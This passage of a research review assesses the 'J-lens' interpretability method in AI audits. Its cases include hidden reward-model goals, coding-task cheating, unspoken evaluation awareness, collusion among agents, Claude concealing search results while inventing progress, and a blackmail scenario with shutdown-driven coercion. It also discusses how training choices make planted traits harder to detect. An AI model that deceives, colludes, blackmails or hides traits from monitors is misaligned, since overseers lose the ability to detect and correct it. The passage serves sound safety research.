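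Judging by the comparison with random layers, the models' learned processing contributes about 0.21. That is still substantial, and the 0.54 that remains after removing the output matrix's part also suggests that the layers have learned something in common.

The image experiments also gave mixed results. Across three sizes of Qwen3-VL, mapped lens vectors changed the object the model named in 84%, 77% and 77% of tests. This was only about six percentage points more often than with mapped output rows. The paper's main text describes these maps as rotations, but according to the appendix they were unrestricted linear maps, and rotations were run only on the smallest model.

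The agreement between models isn't specific to the J-lens either. Murphy and Brostow found a CKA of 0.76 between the models' ordinary internal states, or 0.88 after limiting extreme values. The agreement therefore supports the idea that trained models organize concepts in similar ways, but it is not evidence that they share a workspace.

Murphy and Brostow's tests on image encoders trained to match pictures with captions show why random layers are a useful control. The lens vectors of different trained encoders agreed, with scores of 0.41 to 0.64. When the encoders had random image layers but kept the trained text component, which supplies the word vectors, they scored 0.40 to 0.77. The text component could therefore produce the agreement without any learned image processing, but the trained encoders' scores alone would have looked like another successful replication.

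## Lens readings in audits of model behavior

In an audit, researchers look for behavior such as deception, often by placing a model in a staged situation. A lens could help because a model may recognize the test, or plan a lie, without writing anything about it. But most audits are case reports that cover a few transcripts, in which the lens shows words that fit one explanation of what the model did. Such a case is better evidence about the lens when researchers know from another source why the model acted as it did. They know this best for model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular trait.

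### Models with a planted trait

Gurnee and colleagues audited a model with a hidden goal planted by other researchers. The model had learned that reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It catered to those biases and concealed that it was doing so.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with a hidden goal, at the start of its responses, and counted how often "reward" or "bias" reached the top 25. The words appeared on recipe requests, questions about the model itself and even "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the goal.

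The comparison model makes this a well-controlled case, but the researchers already knew the goal and counted two words that describe it. Most of the list in their examples consisted of words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot", so an auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to notice the two relevant words among them. Nanda is still very impressed, because uncovering this goal had originally taken many researchers a while.

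The second model's developers first trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat, then on real coding tasks, where it began to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training then improved its behavior in chats but not in longer coding work.

Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding prompts and forced its responses to begin with "I". At that word, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked at the top of the lens's list, even for a request for code to check credit card numbers. Almost none of these words appeared for a baseline model. They were also less common in responses that the tested model began on its own.

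The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before it had practiced any cheating. They might reflect what the model had read about rather than an intention to cheat on the task at hand. They didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding, but this fits both explanations, since the documents were also about code. Nanda is less impressed by this case because he suspects that this kind of misalignment has a strong direction that many methods could find.

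### A label for unspoken evaluation awareness

Unlike a planted goal, which is present on every prompt, evaluation awareness varies from one prompt to the next, so testing whether a lens detects it requires a label for each response. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply this label by adding a section sign (§) to its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test. The model usually doesn't mention testing in its written reasoning.

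The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from the MMLU benchmark and 14.8% of real user conversations. Telling the model that nobody was evaluating it reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested. The sign mainly marks prompts that look like exam questions. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question was test-like, but not where that model had suspected the user of testing it.

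Donnelly and colleagues fitted the J-lens on the original model, so that the lens couldn't pick up the meaning of the sign. They scored each state by the probability that the lens gave to these groups of words:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Extended, evaluation | "evaluation", "test", "exam", "benchmark", "graded", "monitored", "fake" and others |
| Extended, deployment | "production", "customer", "real", "live" and others |
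| Minimal | "evaluation" or "deployment", in one to three spellings |
| From Gurnee and colleagues | "fictional" and "simulation", with 100 everyday nouns as controls |

The 22 readouts used the word groups alone, with the control words subtracted, or as a difference between evaluation and deployment words. Each was an average over layers 24 to 58 of the model's 64. This range came from the relative depth of Claude's workspace layers, so it could not be adjusted to suit the labels.

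They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with the sign scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results from just before the model started reasoning, where the lens did best.

| Prompts | "Fictional" and "simulation", minus controls | Extended evaluation words, minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
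| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The 0.717 is probably too high because it comes from the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions. The BBH result is also hard to interpret because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657.

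The other methods did no better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and the best activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about a state, had 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is reliable, even though the audited model relies on obvious cues.

The test is somewhat unfair to the lens. The sign shows whether the model recognized at any point that it was being tested, but a lens reading taken before the reasoning starts would miss later recognition.

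### Whether narrow training makes a trait easy to read

A model trained intensively on one subject may keep representing that subject everywhere, which would make a trait instilled by that training easier to find than one that developed naturally. Nanda raises this concern about the reward-model case. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the average difference between the states of a narrowly trained model and those of the original model was often enough to reveal the trait.

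Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this depends on the training method. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. They then applied the J-lens, the logit lens and two other techniques to the differences between the trained and original models.

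Some training methods made traits much easier for the techniques to reveal than others did, and the ranking of methods changed from trait to trait. Traits were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a normal stage of training, and generally harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the models that had learned from them, and the J-lens results followed a similar trend. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common remedy, did not reliably make traits harder to find.

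Damage from training can also make a trait harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted medical biases in 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, such as giving lower doses to Asian patients. Among models with this bias, the J-lens showed more relevant words in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). But among models with a gender bias, it showed fewer relevant words in those that had kept more of their chat ability (−0.40).

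Narrow training can make a trait unusually easy to read with a lens, but the effect varies in size and even in direction. An auditor therefore can't infer from a lens's success on one model organism how often the lens would find a similar trait in a production model.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude

The score based on "fictional" and "simulation" performed near chance on Donnelly and colleagues' model, but it had done much better on Claude Opus 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues labeled about 94,000 positions from audit transcripts using descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognize a test without saying so. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

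The difference may partly reflect the words, since "fictional" describes a staged story better than an exam question. It may also reflect the labels. Both methods turn the same state into words, and Nanda expects them to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embeddings, so they could share errors.

Three further checks don't depend on the NLA's labels:

- Steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of prompts.
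- Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets, eight of them by a statistically significant amount.
- Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and 10 scored higher than real chats.

The first two checks are good evidence that the score responds to evaluation awareness or to something closely related. In the third, six evaluations scored no higher than ordinary chats, so it would be hard to set a threshold.

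### Transcripts without a known answer

In one audit, described in Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude didn't mention these claims and reported made-up research progress instead. According to *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the report, Anthropic treated the behavior as deception, including "lying by omission".

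When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens inside the invented results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". They conclude that Claude had recognized an attempted prompt injection and therefore left the results out. Nanda says this explanation would not have been obvious on a first reading of the transcript, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to suggest hypotheses.

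Recognizing the results as fake would explain why Claude ignored them, but not why it invented good news, so the behavior could still be deceptive. The researchers also don't report an intervention on this transcript. They could remove the vectors for "injection" and "fake" and check whether Claude then reports the search results.

In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the fragment "black", then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the readouts as Claude noticing the opportunity for blackmail and considering coercion.

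An attentive reader of these emails would also think of blackmail, without intending to commit it. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, so words like "leverage" are poor evidence of what it would do. Ablating the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 of 180. Nanda objects that suppressing these words also suppresses talk of tests, which could itself change what the model does next.

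The point at which a word appears in a lens reading can also rule out an explanation for it. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong answer with the correct one and didn't tell the user. The lens showed "hiding" as Claude called the tool, before the tool returned the wrong answer. The word therefore couldn't refer to concealing that answer, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private.

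### An automated investigator

Large audits produce too many readouts for people to study by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an AI investigator. The investigator assessed 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts, and could request a readout at any position. A language model scored its answers out of ten, with five points for correctness and five for evidence. Other investigators used SAE features or NLA descriptions instead.

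The investigator with the J-lens did modestly better than the one with SAEs overall. It roughly matched the one with NLAs on four transcripts and did worse on two:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude sees a reward rule that favors even numbers, and gives 42 when asked for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude answers a distressed message in English with a reply in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

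The reference answers came from an earlier study of NLAs, in which people analyzed the transcripts using NLA results. This favored the NLA investigator, which could request the same kind of evidence that produced the answers. In the Russian case, one claim was that Claude represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early, so its investigator rejected the claim and lost points.

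The J-lens may have missed something there, or the reference answer may be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that an NLA, like other decoders that write free text, can add inferences that go beyond the state. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions partly to reduce such false claims, and found that training an NLA for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

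The comparison may also underestimate the J-lens. The investigator using it received readouts from only one layer, despite being told to trust ideas more if they appeared at several. Every investigator had one of the three tools, so the results don't show how many of the claims an investigator could have judged from the transcript alone.

### How often suspicious words appear by chance

An auditor who searches a whole transcript sees a very large number of words. Suppose a transcript has 2,000 tokens and the auditor reads the top ten words for each token at 14 layers, or 280,000 entries in total. If 30 of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would look suspicious, and the lens listed tokens at random, about 84 entries would look suspicious.

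Neighboring positions and layers often show the same words, so these entries would come in clusters, but the expected total would stay the same. If each cluster had 12 entries, the auditor would find about seven suspicious places in a transcript where nothing was wrong. Real readouts are not random, and a transcript about security or fraud would contain more of these words.

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash work in groups and secretly instructed some of them to collude. Just before each reply, they checked the lens's top ten words at 20 layers for any suggesting misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. They found such words in 86 of 100 colluders, but also in 33 of 100 honest counterparts, which had the same task without the secret instructions.

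Suppose that 1% of agents collude and these rates hold. Among 10,000 agents, the words would flag 86 colluders and 3,267 honest agents, so fewer than 3% of the flagged agents would be colluding.

Even these rates are probably optimistic, since Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those especially common in the colluders' readouts. They also tested a general list of 18 words, including "fraud", "secretly" and "scheme", with a different scoring method. Its AUC on the main scenarios averaged 0.745 over four models, but on one model it was 0.395, worse than guessing.

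Preregistering a word list, along with the layers, positions and threshold, would prevent researchers from choosing words because they happened to appear. Donnelly and colleagues' results show that the list still has to suit the task, so researchers could develop it on one set of transcripts and test it on another.

Matched ordinary transcripts would show how often the listed words appear because of the subject alone. A control for the blackmail scenario could keep the affair and the shutdown but make a different executive responsible for each. If "leverage" appeared just as often, the word would be a response to the affair rather than to an opportunity for blackmail. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses this kind of design, pairing 16 customer records that entitle someone to a benefit with 16 that don't and comparing the lens's scores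 for "yes" and "no" at the same positions in each pair.

### From a suggestion to a conclusion

A readout can suggest a hypothesis just by drawing attention to something worth testing, so many false alarms are tolerable if checking them takes little effort. Confirming a hypothesis requires a test that the hypothesis could fail. In the search-results case, a researcher could run such a test without the lens by making the invented results look more or less trustworthy. If Claude left them out because it suspected an injection, it should mention them more often when they look trustworthy.

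An empty readout doesn't prove that a model is behaving well either. The relevant concept may have no token of its own, or it may appear only at a position that nobody checked. Some tasks bypass J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practiced form of misbehavior might do the same. For 14 of 100 colluders in Molinari and Bettineschi's study, the readouts contained none of the listed words, even though the list came from colluders' readouts.

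An empty readout is more informative when the same lens shows the concept in a comparable case. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studies models trained to accept false statements that appear inside a special tag. In the original model, words related to falsity appeared in J-lens readouts well above their usual rate when a statement was false. In the trained models, these words were no more common for false statements than for true ones.

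This is some evidence that the trained models accept the statements. But one of the models had also been rewarded for not mentioning the tag. Such training could change what a model is disposed to say, which the J-lens measures, without changing whether the model can still tell that a statement is false.
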